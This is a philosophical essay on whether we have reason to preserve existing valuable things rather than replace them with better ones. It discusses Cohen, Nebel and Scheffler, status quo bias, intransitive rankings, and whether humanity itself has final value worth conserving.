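Scheffler's requirement of acquaintance also raises a problem about the past. People often value features of their heritage that vanished long before they were born. If they are attached only to their thoughts of these things, it is unclear why they should want to restore the things themselves. And if being attached to a thought of the past can give us a reason to restore something, being attached to a thought of the future should give us a reason to create something. Scheffler would then have trouble explaining why we should rebuild a theatre that has just burned down rather than build one we have always dreamed of. Nebel grants that we usually remember the past in more detail, and more accurately, than we imagine the future. Quigley, whose theory relies on familiarity, accepts that the difference is one of degree.

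### Nebel on what is good for a thing

Nebel's own proposal, object-affecting conservatism, doesn't depend on anyone's attachments. He thinks people who care only about value have misunderstood what it is, because they treat it as a quantity like mass. He distinguishes two kinds of value that aren't quantities of this sort.

A thing has status-value if it is worth caring about for its own sake. People are the clearest example, and Nebel compares the idea with Kant's claim that people have a dignity and not a price. Status-value isn't something we should try to increase. The other kind of value is a thing's own good, meaning how well things go for it. This can increase or decrease, but each person's good is separate, so a gain to one person doesn't give back what another has lost.

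Nebel connects these by saying that if something has status-value, we have reason to want things to go well for it. If surviving would be better for it, we have reason to preserve it, even if we could replace it with something equally worth caring about. The Nazi Party has a good, since things can go well or badly for it, but we have no reason to want them to go well, because the party isn't worth caring about for its own sake.

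Valuing particular things explains the bias towards existing things if we add a principle many philosophers accept, that it can't be better for someone to come into existence than never to exist. A common argument for it is that if a woman had never existed, there would have been nobody for whom this was worse. If the same is true of statues, an owner who refuses to have a new statue made doesn't make things worse for that statue, but if he melts down the old one, he does make things worse for it. So he has a reason to keep the old statue for its own sake, and no such reason to have the new one made.

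Nebel argues that survival can still be good for a thing, even though a thing that doesn't survive no longer exists. He says we should compare whole lives. If a woman could die at forty or at eighty, she exists in both cases, and the longer life may be better for her. He says friendships can also be better because they last longer.

### What Nebel's proposal explains

Object-affecting conservatism helps explain the contrast between Ben and Clara, which the vessel argument left unresolved. Clara, who values each statue for its own sake, accepts any better one. On Nebel's view, she is wrong to think she has any reason to have the new statue *for its sake*. She may have other reasons to want it, such as the enjoyment it would give people.

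Clara could reply that she wants the new statue for the sake of the world. If she means that it would add to a total of impersonal goodness, Nebel would be suspicious, because he finds that conception of value deeply unattractive. If he is wrong, and we have reason to make the world contain more beauty, that reason must be weighed against the reason to keep the old statue. He doesn't say how strong either reason would be, so Clara might still be right to accept the offer.

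His view also gives better answers to the puzzles about timing. An owner might have to decide, before a statue is made, whether to schedule its replacement. If the statue will exist whatever she decides, she already has a reason not to cut its existence short. If the old statue is certain to be lost, she can regret this for its sake, whether or not she can choose the design of the new one.

Nebel's view gives less support to Cohen in the case of the fourteen-year-old mother. If it isn't better for her son to exist than never to have existed, a stranger has no reason, for the boy's sake, to be glad that she didn't wait. It also isn't clear that Nebel's view favours the beginning history in O'Brien's Mirrored Histories, since *o* exists for equally long in both. Quigley suggests that the view might support O'Brien's preference, but it would do so only if it were bad for *o* to come to an end,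 independently of how long it had lasted.

Nebel can easily explain the case of pleasure. Pleasure is worth wanting as an end, but it is good for the person who feels it, and we don't care about a pleasant sensation for its own sake. So we wrong nothing by replacing it with a better one. If things can be good or bad for a chalk drawing at all, it may be bad for the drawing if someone rubs it out before the artist meant it to fade, but not good for it to last for ever. Nebel says something similar about songs and conversations, which can end too early but can also go on too long. This differs from Shiffrin's suggestion because Nebel is asking what is good for the song, not what makes it more valuable.

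### Can a statue or a college have a good?

So far, the argument works best for people, whose lives can clearly go better or worse. Most of Cohen's examples aren't people, and Nebel admits that philosophers reasonably disagree about what can have a good. On the narrowest view, only sentient beings can. The American philosopher Richard Kraut extends the idea to plants, and Nebel takes Kraut's view to cover artefacts and purposeful activities too, since it is good for them to be better able to achieve their purpose. Judith Jarvis Thomson, another American philosopher, includes all inanimate objects, and says that the good of those that aren't artefacts depends on what human beings want. Nebel prefers the broader views, but his conservatism doesn't depend on them. He thinks that chipping a sculpture is bad for it, and that grinding it up to reuse the material is even worse for it.

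We do talk in this way, but we also say that rust is bad for a car, and few people would keep a car out of the rain for the car's sake. The Canadian philosopher Wayne Sumner was willing to accept that mountains and stars can fare better or worse on some scale of perfection, but he doubted that we have any reason to want them to fare better, because they have no point of view. If he is right, a statue may have a good without giving us any reason to promote it. Nebel has to say that the statue also has status-value, which someone willing to melt it down might deny.

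It can also be hard to say what is good for a statue. Nebel suggests that the good of an artwork may depend on the artist's intentions, and he uses this to explain why chalk drawings needn't last. But in Cohen's example, the sculptor himself wants to melt the bronze. If his present intentions determine what is good for the statue, melting it is no worse for the statue than rain is for the chalk drawing, and the owner's reason to refuse disappears. Nebel could say that only the sculptor's intentions when he made the statue count, but then he would have to accept that recasting a bronze does it no harm if the artist always planned to recast it, however beautiful it is.

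All Souls is a better candidate, because it has purposes and its fellows speak naturally of what would be good for the college. But this may work against Cohen. If the purpose of All Souls is scholarship, then a donation that pays for more scholarship seems good for it. Object-affecting conservatism would then give the fellows a reason to accept the donation, unless the change went so deep that the old college ceased to exist. A fellow who opposed the donation could argue that independence is also one of the college's purposes, but that argument would be about what All Souls is for, and the fact that the college already exists would not settle it.

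Nebel recognises that if only sentient beings have a good, his view covers much less than Cohen wanted. He suggests that we might then add another principle, such as Scheffler's, or conclude that our reluctance to replace other things is unjustified. He also allows that his view may be false.

### Bringing things back

Quigley thinks Nebel's proposal handles restoration no better than Cohen's. Suppose we destroy a statue and replace it with one of equal or slightly greater value, and can then restore the original by destroying the replacement. It is unclear why the original should still have status-value once it no longer exists, though Quigley allows that it may deserve respect in the way the dead do. Even if it does, the replacement presumably has status-value too. If anything, Quigley says, we should favour the replacement, since the harm to the original has already been done.

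Nebel answers that we might have reason to restore the original if it would be good for it to exist again. This is consistent with his view that coming into existence is no benefit, because the original has already existed and restoring it would lengthen its existence overall. But restoring the old statue would also mean destroying its replacement. If this would give the old statue another hundred years and deprive the new one of a hundred, Nebel's theory seems to give the owner equally strong reasons on both sides. The theory does avoid Cohen's problem, in which the bias switches to the new statue as soon as it exists, but it doesn't give the owner a special reason to be loyal to the old one.

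Quigley is right that only attachment, which takes time to fade, explains this loyalty well, but it is less clear that every theory ought to explain it. Suppose a couple's child dies, and they later have another. If they could bring back the first child by ending the life of the second, they must not do it, even while the second is a newborn and they are still grieving for the first. Attitudinal conservatism gives them a reason to make the exchange, since they are more attached to the child they lost, and we have to appeal to the baby's rights to explain why they may not act on it. Nebel's view provides reasons on both sides, which may therefore be an advantage in the case of people, though it is a disadvantage in the case of colleges.

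The table below sets the three theories against the cases. All the reasons in it are pro tanto.

| Case | Existential (Cohen) | Attitudinal (Scheffler) | Object-affecting (Nebel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jill could destroy a finished painting to make another | Reason to keep it | Reason to keep it only if she values it | Reason to keep it if paintings have status-value and a good |
| You could exchange one of Diana's dresses for an equally valuable one | Reason to keep it | Reason to keep it if you are attached to that dress | Reason to keep it if dresses have status-value and a good |
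| A chalk drawing is fading | Reason to preserve it | No reason to preserve it for ever if we value it as something that fades | No reason to preserve it beyond the time that is good for it |
| A slightly greater pleasure could replace a present one | Reason to keep the present pleasure | No reason, because we aren't attached to it | No reason, because pleasure matters for the sake of the person who feels it |
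| Only other people value a thing | Reason to keep it | Reason only through those people, such as not harming them | Reason to keep it if it has status-value and a good |
| Nobody knows about a beautiful planet | Reason to keep it | No reason | Reason to keep it if planets have status-value and a good |
| A slightly better thing has just replaced an old one, and we could reverse the change | Reason to keep the replacement | Reason to restore the original until attachments shift | Reasons on both sides, if both things have status-value and a good |

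## Is preferring the less valuable thing irrational?

Cohen, Scheffler and Nebel think that an owner can have good reason to keep a statue worth 10 when he could have one worth 11 instead. Critics reply that the owner is making a mistake, though they disagree about what the mistake is.

### Status quo bias

People often prefer an option because it is the one they already have. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, describe a survey of two groups of electricity customers in California, one with much more reliable service than the other. Each customer chose among six combinations of reliability and price, including the one they already had. In the group with reliable service, 60.2 per cent chose to keep it, and only 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the group with unreliable service, 58.3 per cent chose to keep it, and only 5.8 per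 cent chose the reliable service. Unless the two groups had very different tastes, many of these people would have chosen differently if they had started with a different service.

Bostrom and Ord, defending technologies that might make people more intelligent, define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. To detect it, they propose that anyone who opposes a change in one direction should consider a change in the opposite direction.

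Suppose a college has 70 fellows, and one of them thinks it would be worse with 80. We ask him whether it would be better with 60. If he thinks that would be worse too, he is committed to 70 being a local optimum, meaning that a small change either way would make things worse. But the college could have had any number of fellows from 20 to 200, and it would be a coincidence if it had ended up with the best one. So he owes us an explanation. If he can't give one, we have reason to suspect that he prefers 70 because that is how many fellows there are.

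He may have a good explanation, such as that the college has 70 rooms and couldn't easily build more. Bostrom and Ord accept explanations that appeal to the cost of a change or the risk that it will go badly. For example, they think it might be reasonable to oppose making everyone four inches taller, because clothes and buildings fit people as they are.

The owner of the statue seems to fail the test, because he won't exchange a statue worth 10 for one worth 11 or for one worth 9. He refuses because either exchange would destroy the statue he has, not because he holds the absurd view that 10 is the ideal amount of beauty for a statue. If he had been choosing between two designs, he would have chosen the one worth 11. The loss of the old statue counts against an exchange in the way that the trouble of making it would, except that nobody bears the loss.

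So whether he passes the test depends on whether the loss of a valuable thing counts against an exchange, beyond the loss of its value. Cohen denied that the test applied to him. Chappell (2008), in *The Question of Conservatism*, quotes a note in which Cohen points to a paragraph near the start of Bostrom and Ord's article, where they say that they are asking only about long-term consequences and leave open whether there are moral constraints on how we bring them about.

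Nebel (2015) argues in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* that this does not exempt Cohen's view from the test. Even someone who rejects consequentialism can think that the world is better in one respect when people keep the valuable things they have reason to keep. If Cohen's view implies this, it is partly a view about which outcomes are better, so the test applies to it.

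Nebel thinks Cohen can pass the test. He defines status quo bias more neutrally, as a disposition to prefer a state of affairs because it is the status quo, and argues that this disposition is sometimes rational. If Cohen is right, we have reason to preserve valuable things that exist, and we wouldn't have this reason if they weren't part of the status quo. Nebel doesn't claim that being the status quo is itself a reason to prefer something. In the Bible, God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives him ten more. Job can reasonably wish he had kept the family he had, and not just because he was used to them.

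This defence doesn't cover every preference for what we have. In 1985 the Coca-Cola Company replaced its original drink with a sweeter one that had done much better in blind taste tests, and customers were so angry that the company brought the old one back. Nebel doubts that Cohen's principle justifies their anger, because the original drink wasn't valuable for its own sake, although some people may have seen it as part of their culture.

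Nebel also defends the disposition against people who think preferences are irrational only if they are uninformed or arbitrary. Someone who knows all the facts may still prefer what he has. Caring about which state of affairs exists *now* need not be arbitrary either, because "now" picks out a time much as "I" picks out a person, and few people think it is arbitrary to care about what happens to oneself.

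### Would we believe it anyway?

Nebel says he isn't offering a new argument for Cohen's principle. His defence shows that the bias can be rational if the principle is true, so it can't reassure someone who suspects that we find the principle plausible only because we are biased.

*Against Conservatism About Value* first argues that status quo bias would lead us to accept Cohen's principle even if it were false, since the principle requires almost exactly what the bias inclines us to do. The essay is a blogger's reply to Chappell's remark that Cohen had found "the best objection to utilitarianism I have ever encountered". A commenter on Chappell's 2008 post had made a similar objection, and added that Cohen's intuitions have the same suspect origin whether his claim is about value or about the things that have it.

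One reply is that the bias might be wise. *Wisdom of the Established Pattern* (2023) briefly defends this view, suggesting that our innate inclinations probably have some lasting adaptive value. But Bostrom and Ord point out that evolution selects for whatever spreads our genes, which may not make our lives go well. Evolution is even less likely to have made us good judges of when to keep a statue.

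A better reply is that some of our preferences for existing things survive reflection and others don't. In one of Nebel's examples, a genie offers to switch British drivers to the right-hand side of the road, with no accidents and no cost. Many people would say that the British have no reason to refuse just because they drive on the left now. Someone who learns that he prefers his investments only because he inherited them may feel a little foolish and reconsider. But if he learns that he would have been just as loyal to a different friend, had he met her first, he probably won't feel any less loyal to the friend he has. If status quo bias were the whole explanation, we would expect his loyalty to weaken too.

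This reply is much less effective for Cohen's artworks than for friends. Status quo bias can survive reflection, and where two bronze statues differ only in beauty, any reluctance to exchange them may be the same kind that the electricity customers felt. Mirrored Histories, in which *o* exists either always until a certain moment or always after it, avoids part of the problem because neither history is the status quo. But people also tend to give losses more weight than equal gains. This tendency may help to produce status quo bias, and it would lead people to prefer the history in which nothing is lost.

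Bostrom and Ord have a second test that challenges the size of the bias. Suppose a poison in the water is about to lower everyone's intelligence by 10 points, and doctors can offset this with a safe treatment that permanently raises it by 10. It seems clear that people should take the treatment. Years later the poison is about to disappear, so everyone will become 10 points more intelligent than they have ever been. If it would be absurd to add more poison to the water to prevent this, then a gain of 10 points is worth having, and it would have been worth having even if there had never been any poison.

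A conservative might say that the gain would disrupt a valuable way of life. She can't easily object that adding poison is an action and refusing the treatment isn't, because Cohen thinks we sometimes have to act to preserve valuable things. If the way of life isn't worth preserving with poison, it probably isn't worth preserving by refusing enhancement. So even if there is a reason to conserve, it is weaker here than the reason to accept the gain. Nebel allows that this may be true, and calls his defence of the person who refuses enhancement a partial rescue. He warns that people who accept Cohen's principle may give it too much weight and use it to rationalise their attachment to the status quo.

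So the charge of status quo bias doesn't refute Cohen, but it is a good reason to distrust our judgements about how large Δ is, especially for statues.

### Is the thing we keep really the more valuable one?

Cohen says that we can have more reason to keep the less valuable of two things. Some philosophers would say that the meaning of "valuable" rules this out. On a *buck-passing* account of value, which Scanlon made well known, a thing is valuable if it has other properties that give us reasons to want it, protect it and so on. If the owner has more reason to want the old statue, it seems to follow that the old statue is more valuable, and that he maximises value by keeping it.

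*Cohen-Conservatism revisited* (Chappell 2008) reports a version of this objection from an October 2008 workshop where Cohen discussed his view. One participant said that if it is reasonable to prefer the lesser thing, some feature of it must make this reasonable, such as its existence or its connection with us. But then why not say that this feature adds to the thing's value? Sass raises a related doubt about our responses to examples. We can stipulate that an old building is slightly less valuable than the office block that would replace it, but someone who thinks we have more reason to keep the old building may really be judging it more valuable.

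Chappell suggests that the buck-passer could define value using only the detached, impersonal reasons that anyone has. More particular or personal reasons could then favour the lesser thing without making it more valuable. On this interpretation, Cohen and the maximiser agree about how much value each thing has but disagree about how we should respond to value. Cohen thinks we should cherish the things that have it instead of trying to produce as much of it as possible.

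This works well for Cohen's eraser, since his reason to keep it was personal. It works less well for the statue, because Cohen thinks a stranger also has a reason to want the old statue to survive, and that reason seems impersonal too.

In reply to a reader, Chappell suggests instead that value both makes a possible thing more worth choosing and makes an actual thing worth preserving. He imagines someone who owns neither a Tintoretto nor a slightly better Picasso. She could happily choose the Picasso, but if she already owned the Tintoretto, it would be harder to give up. The paintings are the same in both cases, so the amount or kind of value they have can't explain the difference.

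We can therefore measure a thing's value by how much reason we would have to choose it if nothing yet existed. The new statue is worth more than the old one because a patron who had neither would have more reason to commission it. The owner can agree and still say, without contradicting himself, that he has more reason to keep the old one. Chappell suspects that Cohen would object only to replacing the statue we have, and not to time travellers going back and arranging for the better one to be made instead.

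The critic could insist on using "value" for whatever our reasons favour overall. With a bias of 3, the old statue would then be worth 13 and the new one 11. But if the owner made the exchange, the new statue would be worth 14, and the old one, if we could bring it back, would be worth only 10. Each statue's value would therefore depend on which of them existed at the time. Someone who maximised value in this sense would often do what Cohen recommends, so the critic's definition would not show that keeping the old statue is irrational. Chappell had already observed that a follower of Cohen could be a consequentialist of a sort, who maximises the quantity of preserved or pre-existing value.

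The accusation that Cohen contradicts himself therefore fails. Sass's doubt, which also arose over All Souls, is more serious because it doesn't depend on a definition.

### A ranking that doesn't add up

Cohen's view may still be incoherent when there are more than two options. O'Brien considers three possibilities for a valuable object: nobody ever creates it, someone creates it and keeps it, or someone creates it and later destroys it.

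A conservative thinks it is better to keep *o* than to destroy it. But conservatism gives her no reason to create *o*, so as far as conservatism goes, she is neutral between never creating it and creating it and then keeping it. Conservatism also gives her no reason to avoid creating things that won't last, such as ice swans, so she is likewise neutral between never creating *o* and creating it and then destroying it.

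If being neutral means thinking that two outcomes are equally good, she is in trouble. Creating and keeping *o* is exactly as good as never creating it, and so is creating and destroying it. It follows that keeping it and destroying it are equally good, which she denies. (If two women are both exactly as tall as a third, they must be the same height.)

The British philosopher John Broome uses the same reasoning against the view that adding a happy person to the world is neither good nor bad. If having no child is exactly as good as having a happy child, and exactly as good as having an even happier one, then having the happier child can't be better than having the less happy one. Broome thinks views that imply otherwise are defective because "better than" and "as good as" are comparisons, like "taller than" and "as tall as", and are transitive as part of their meaning. If A is better than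 B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C.

A conservative can reply that she is describing the reasons she would have in a choice between two outcomes, not ranking outcomes by how good they are. The reasons for an option can depend on the alternative, whereas a woman's height doesn't depend on whom we compare her with. If *o* will exist at some point whatever she chooses, she has a reason to keep it for its own sake. If the alternative is never creating *o*, there is nothing yet for whose sake she could act. So having no reason to prefer either outcome doesn't mean they are equally good, and she can consistently have a reason in one of the three comparisons and none in the other two.

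This is a good answer, but adding ordinary value to the example reveals a drawback. Suppose a patron is choosing what to put in her courtyard for the next three years. She could have a statue and keep it, which would be worth 30 in total. She could have the same statue for a year and then melt it down to make a better one, for a total of 34. Or she could have a fountain, for a total of 32. If the statue will exist either way, her bias adds 6 to keeping it.

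| The two options | How she compares them | What she should choose |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the statue, or replace it after a year | 30 + 6 against 34, because the statue will exist either way | Keep it |
| Replace the statue after a year, or have the fountain | 34 against 32 | Replace it |
| Have the fountain, or keep the statue | 32 against 30 | Have the fountain |

Whichever option she picks, there is another she should choose over it. If these were judgements about which outcome is better, they could not all be true, just as three women standing in a circle cannot each be taller than the next.

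On C3, the version of Cohen's thesis that gives us reason to conserve whatever will exist regardless of our choice, the bias doesn't apply when all three options are open, because the statue won't exist if she has the fountain. So she orders the statue, planning to replace it. A year later, the fountain is no longer an option. The statue now exists whatever she does, so the bias applies and she keeps it. She ends up with 30, having turned down a fountain worth 32.

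The patron can avoid this by predicting what she will do. If she knows that she won't be willing to melt down the statue, she should choose the fountain at the start. But she can't get the 34 unless she can bind herself in advance. So O'Brien's pattern doesn't refute conservatism about reasons, but it does show that conservatism can keep her from getting a more valuable outcome.

### Preferences that change with what exists

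Nebel discusses a related worry, that someone who has *x* may prefer it to *y* but would prefer *y* to *x* if she had *y*. He answers with a model from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which preferences depend on a reference point. She prefers *x* from one reference point and *y* from another, so she never has both preferences at once.

This may seem to make it too easy to justify sour grapes, where someone stops wanting a thing because she can't have it. In an example Nebel takes from the philosopher Dale Dorsey, Erin spends years trying to become a dancer, fails, takes up painting and trains herself to prefer it. If she then learned that she could succeed as a dancer after all, Nebel thinks Cohen's principle would give her some reason to go on painting, because she would lose her idea of herself as a painter if she stopped. But he thinks this reason may be very weak.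 By contrast, he thinks people who come to prefer their own oppression have strong reasons to want to be free, and that oppression isn't a valuable thing to conserve.

Nebel also considers the philosopher Larry Temkin's more radical argument that "all things considered better than" may not be transitive. Two years of terrible torture seem better than four years of slightly milder torture, which seem better than eight years of something milder still. If we continue, we eventually reach a mild discomfort that lasts a very long time, such as one extra mosquito bite a month, and almost everyone would prefer that to the torture. If Temkin is right, there may be no single ranking to guide our choices, and Nebel suggests that we might instead compare each option with the status quo.

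The proposal would help Cohen, but Nebel says only that it is worth considering. Cohen doesn't need it if his claim is about reasons. Relying on it would also be risky, because most philosophers are more confident that betterness is transitive than that we should refuse a slightly better statue.

### Replacing things again and again

The main argument of the blog post *Against Conservatism About Value* is that conservatives face a problem however long they say a loss goes on being bad.

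If the loss is bad only at the moment it happens, a large enough gain can make up for it. Suppose replacing a child has a value of −1,000, and the new child would be happier by 1,500. The parents should then replace their child, a conclusion Cohen's view was supposed to avoid.

A reader replied that conservatives should be moderate, accepting replacement when the improvement is large enough and rejecting it only when the improvement is marginal. (In the case of children, we can also appeal to their rights.) But even a marginal improvement adds up over time. Suppose the old statue is worth 10 a year, the new one is worth 11, and losing the old one is a one-time loss of 3. After three years, the gains offset the loss. Counting the loss only once would therefore give almost no protection to anything that lasts, including most of the things Cohen wanted to protect.

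So it seems that the loss should count for as long as the old thing would have lasted. The blogger objects with an example in which a person who would otherwise have lived for ever dies after a hundred years and is replaced by someone slightly happier, who is replaced a hundred years later by someone happier still, and so on. A conservative of this kind thinks each replacement makes things worse. After an enormous number of replacements, the people alive are extremely happy, yet she has to say that the world is worse than if the first, barely happy person had lived on.

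The reader was not persuaded, because he thought a world without death might well be better than one in which even very happy people die after a century. That seems reasonable for people, but it doesn't help with statues. Suppose we replace a statue worth 10 a year with one worth 11, then one worth 12, and so on, until after a hundred exchanges we have a statue worth 110 a year. If each lost statue would have lasted for ever and its loss counts for 3 a year, the losses add up to 300 a year. The conservative would have to say that keeping the first statue would have been better.

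C3 lets her avoid this conclusion. At the start, only the first statue exists whatever she does, so only its loss counts against the series. A loss of 3 a year is small compared with an eventual gain of 100 a year, so she can approve of the series as a whole. But when any particular exchange comes up, the current statue exists and the next one is only 1 better, so she refuses and, like the patron with the courtyard, doesn't carry out a plan she approves of.

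She would, however, accept a single exchange of the first statue for the one worth 110. Accepting the large step while refusing each of the small ones need not be inconsistent, because the small steps destroy a hundred statues and the large step destroys one, a difference that should matter to someone who cares about particular statues. But she can't judge every offer on its own and expect to do well in the long run, since a person who always refuses slight improvements may miss a very great one. Cohen allowed that large improvements can justify replacement, so he has to let the conservative look ahead and sometimes give up a thing she cherishes for one that is only slightly better, because of what the exchange will lead to.

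## Is humanity something that can be valued in this way?

It is less clear what we would keep if we conserved humanity than what an owner keeps when he refuses to melt down a statue, because a statue is a single object. We might keep the people alive now, or humankind, which outlasts each of them, or human nature, the traits that human beings typically have. Each of these could be a bearer of value, and we could lose one without losing the others.

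Cohen says little about whether he has particular value or personal value in mind. In *Cohen’s Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) work from a few remarks he makes about genetic engineering. Cohen imagines that we could rid ourselves of envy, and says he wouldn't want to eliminate all of our bad features. He conjectures that this is partly because they belong to "the package that makes human beings the particular valuable creatures that we personally cherish". He then argues for preserving human beings as they are because they have a certain form of value and because "they are us", so he appeals to both particular and personal value.

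Envy is a trait, so Cohen seems to be defending human nature. Pugh and colleagues think this gives opponents of genetic engineering a better argument than their usual ones. Those opponents have trouble explaining why the traits evolution happened to give us should be special, and Cohen's view doesn't require them to be. If evolution had given us a different but valuable nature, we would have the same reason to conserve that one.

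But Pugh and colleagues also point out that only particular people exist, and that people who haven't been born don't yet have a human nature to conserve. So unless humanity is itself an existing thing, Cohen's argument applies only to changes we make to ourselves. C3, which gives us reason to conserve whatever will exist regardless of our choice, doesn't help much. Any large change in how people live affects who has children with whom, and when, so after a few generations hardly anyone alive will be someone who would have existed whatever we did.

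Many individuals can also share the same nature, as many statues can share the same beauty. Someone who cared only that beings with human traits exist would have no objection to killing everyone alive if beings with exactly the same traits replaced them. That is close to the attitude Cohen criticises, in which the particular thing doesn't matter.

### Killing, childlessness and gradual change

Suppose beings at least as valuable as us could replace us in three ways. A virus might kill everyone tonight, and the successors might move into our cities tomorrow. People might all freely decide to have no more children, then live out long, comfortable lives while the successors gradually took over their work. Or parents in each generation might alter their children slightly, until their descendants were as different from us as we are from chimpanzees.

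| | The people now alive | Humankind as a continuing whole | Human nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| A virus kills everyone | All die early | Ends at once | Ends, unless the successors share it |
| Everyone stops having children | All live full lives | Ends with the last death | Ends with the last death, unless the successors share it |
| Parents alter their children by degrees | All live full lives | Continues, if descent is enough | Changes, and may end at some point |

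We can easily object to the virus without deciding whether humankind has any value of its own, because each person is valuable, is worth caring about for his or her own sake, and has a right not to be killed.

Nobody dies early if humanity ends because people stop having children, so an objection to that has to rest on something else. It could be that many happy lives would be prevented, or that humankind would be lost. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that even if humanity doesn't go extinct, billions of people will die, many of them horribly and too soon. The main difference seems to be that other people will survive them, and he asks why that matters.

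Some philosophers think humanity's survival isn't important in itself. In *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them psychologically. She argues that a contractualist, who thinks right acts are those we could justify to each person, can accept only the last two. Neither would apply if people freely chose not to have children and nobody suffered from it.

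Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, calls a position like this an equivalence view, because on it how bad extinction is depends entirely on how it comes about. On a further-loss view, something bad would also have happened even if the process had harmed nobody. Cohen's conservatism would imply a further-loss view if humankind were a valuable thing in its own right.

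### Frick on the final value of humanity

The philosopher Johann Frick defends that claim in *On the survival of humanity* (2017), which compares two answers to the question of why we should ensure that humanity survives. One is that we have reason to maximise the number of happy lives ever lived. The other, which he favours, is that humanity itself has final value, and that seeking to sustain it is the right response to this value. He thinks humanity is valuable in something like the way that natural wonders and great works of art are.

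The answer based on happy lives conflicts with what Frick and others call the intuition of neutrality, a view of population that Broome attacks. A couple who could have a happy child but don't want one don't seem to do anything regrettable by remaining childless. But if the absence of each child is neutral, it is hard to see how the absence of billions could be a catastrophe.

Frick can say that the catastrophe is instead the end of humanity, which already exists and will end if nobody has children. Similarly, All Souls would close if it stopped electing fellows. A fellow who wants the college to survive has a reason to elect new members, but this reason doesn't have to be that election would be good for them. She may not know who the candidates are. Our reason to make sure that there are future people can likewise be that humanity needs them, and not that they would benefit from existing.

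The two answers also differ on how many people there should be. If we should maximise happy lives, a future with twenty billion people is better than one with ten billion equally happy people. Someone who values humanity needn't agree, just as someone who wants the albatross to survive needn't want as many albatrosses as possible. She wants enough people, living well enough, for humanity to continue. A couple can therefore remain childless and still respond properly to humanity's value, as long as enough other people have children.

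Frick discusses one problem with the intuition of neutrality, Broome's "greediness objection". Suppose a policy makes a living woman slightly worse off and also leads to the birth of a happy child. We might say that a world with the child is neither better nor worse than a world without him, though not equal to it either. But then the child's birth may cancel out the harm to the woman, making the policy as a whole neither better nor worse than doing nothing. That seems wrong, because the harm should still count against the policy. Anyone who relies on the intuition needs an answer to this objection, but the claim that humanity has final value doesn't depend on the intuition. Someone who thinks it is good to add happy people can accept both of Frick's answers, and so has two reasons to prevent extinction.

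Frick draws on Cohen, citing an early version of his essay from 2004. According to Nebel, Frick also reads Cohen's conservatism as a claim about non-instrumental value. But Frick's claim that humanity has final value is weaker than Cohen's. The bronze statue has final value too, and Clara, who values each statue for its own sake, would still exchange it for a better one. If she thought about humanity as she thinks about statues, she would agree with Frick's claim and regret our extinction, but she would accept our extinction if something better took our place. To disagree with her, someone has to add a bias towards what exists.

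We would also need to know what counts as the survival of humanity. Finneron-Burns (2024) notes in *‘Humanity’* that Frick raises this question at the end of his paper but gives no positive answer, so his argument leaves open whether non-human successors could carry humanity on. She thinks few people, when pressed, take humanity to be simply all living humans. They seem to think of it as something like a corporate entity, independent of the people who make it up.

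She also suspects that many people build their reasons for valuing humanity into their definition of it. Someone who defines humanity as the beings who make art and recognise moral reasons would have to include a species from another planet that did both. They would also have to say that humanity had died out if our descendants lost these abilities, even if people were still having children. These conclusions are not absurd, but someone who accepts them is far from Cohen's remark that "they are us".

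### Scheffler on the chain of generations

Scheffler agrees with Frick that our main reasons to care about future generations don't come from a duty to benefit them, but he bases those reasons on what we already value. In the chapter *Attachment and Axiology*, he contrasts this approach with the search for a population axiology, a principle for ranking outcomes that contain different numbers of people.

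Scheffler begins from thought experiments. In one, you know that you will live a normal life, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after you die. In another, which he takes from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, everyone has become infertile, but nobody dies early. Scheffler expects that we would be deeply distressed all the same, and that many of our activities would come to seem pointless. A scientist might wonder why she should work on a cure that will take fifty years to develop. In a passage from his earlier book *Death and the Afterlife*, reproduced in Boston Review under the same title, Scheffler concludes that in one specific sense our own survival matters less to us than the survival of the human race.

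He gives four kinds of reasons for wanting people to go on existing. We have an interest in their existing, because much of what we do would otherwise lose its point. We also love humanity and want it to do well. We value other things, such as music and scientific inquiry, that can't continue unless people carry them on. Finally, there is a kind of reciprocity, because future people depend on us for their existence and we depend on them for the point of much that we do.

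Scheffler thinks these reasons all rest on attachments we already have, so he can explain why we care about people we will never meet. We can't be attached to someone who has never existed, but we can be attached to humanity, which exists now, and this attachment involves wanting it to continue. A member of an old choir can want it to have singers in a hundred years without being attached to any of those singers.

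Of these reasons, love probably matters most in deciding whether humanity can have the kind of value Cohen describes. If we wanted successors only to give our work a point, we would value them partly as a means, and other beings might serve just as well. The scientist's cure, for example, would help any creatures who got the disease. But Scheffler thinks our interest in human survival is so great partly because human survival already matters to us.

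On his view of survival, what matters to us is that "the causal and temporal chain of generations should continue" (from his book, quoted in Crocker 2021). Future human beings must be related in familiar ways to those before and after them. If everyone died and similar creatures evolved on the same planet a million years later, the chain would have ended.

Crocker doubts that the concerns Scheffler describes depend so much on this chain. Suppose everyone dies in a plague, and a century later machines thaw some frozen embryos and raise the children, who learn our languages and finish our research. Their relation to us would be unfamiliar, but most of us would surely find the prospect comforting. We would probably find it less comforting if the children resembled us only by coincidence. So some connection with us seems to matter, but perhaps not the one between ordinary parents and children.

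Scheffler's reasons also apply only to people who have the attachments. The philosopher Toby Handfield draws a bleaker conclusion from a similar idea. He argues that the main reasons to delay our extinction are partial and will come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. There may also be impartial reasons to delay it, but he thinks these are likely to reverse with time and favor hastening it. Our descendants may then face a tragic conflict between loyalty to their own projects and an impartial duty to die out. If Frick is right, this duty has to compete with an impartial reason to keep humanity going. The strength of that reason depends on whether humanity would then still have the value it has now.

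### Can things go well or badly for humankind?

Nebel thinks we have reason to preserve a thing when it is worth caring about for its own sake and surviving would be good for it. He doesn't discuss humankind. People clearly meet both conditions, so on his view we have a strong reason to oppose the virus. But if everyone stopped having children, on his view we would have a reason to object only if this were bad for humankind itself, apart from any harm to individual people.

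Suppose humanity dies out in a way that is bad for no human being. Everyone alive has a good life and is content to be childless. The outcome isn't worse for the people who are never born either, since Nebel accepts that existing can't be better for someone than never existing. If this future is still bad for anyone or anything, it has to be bad for humankind.

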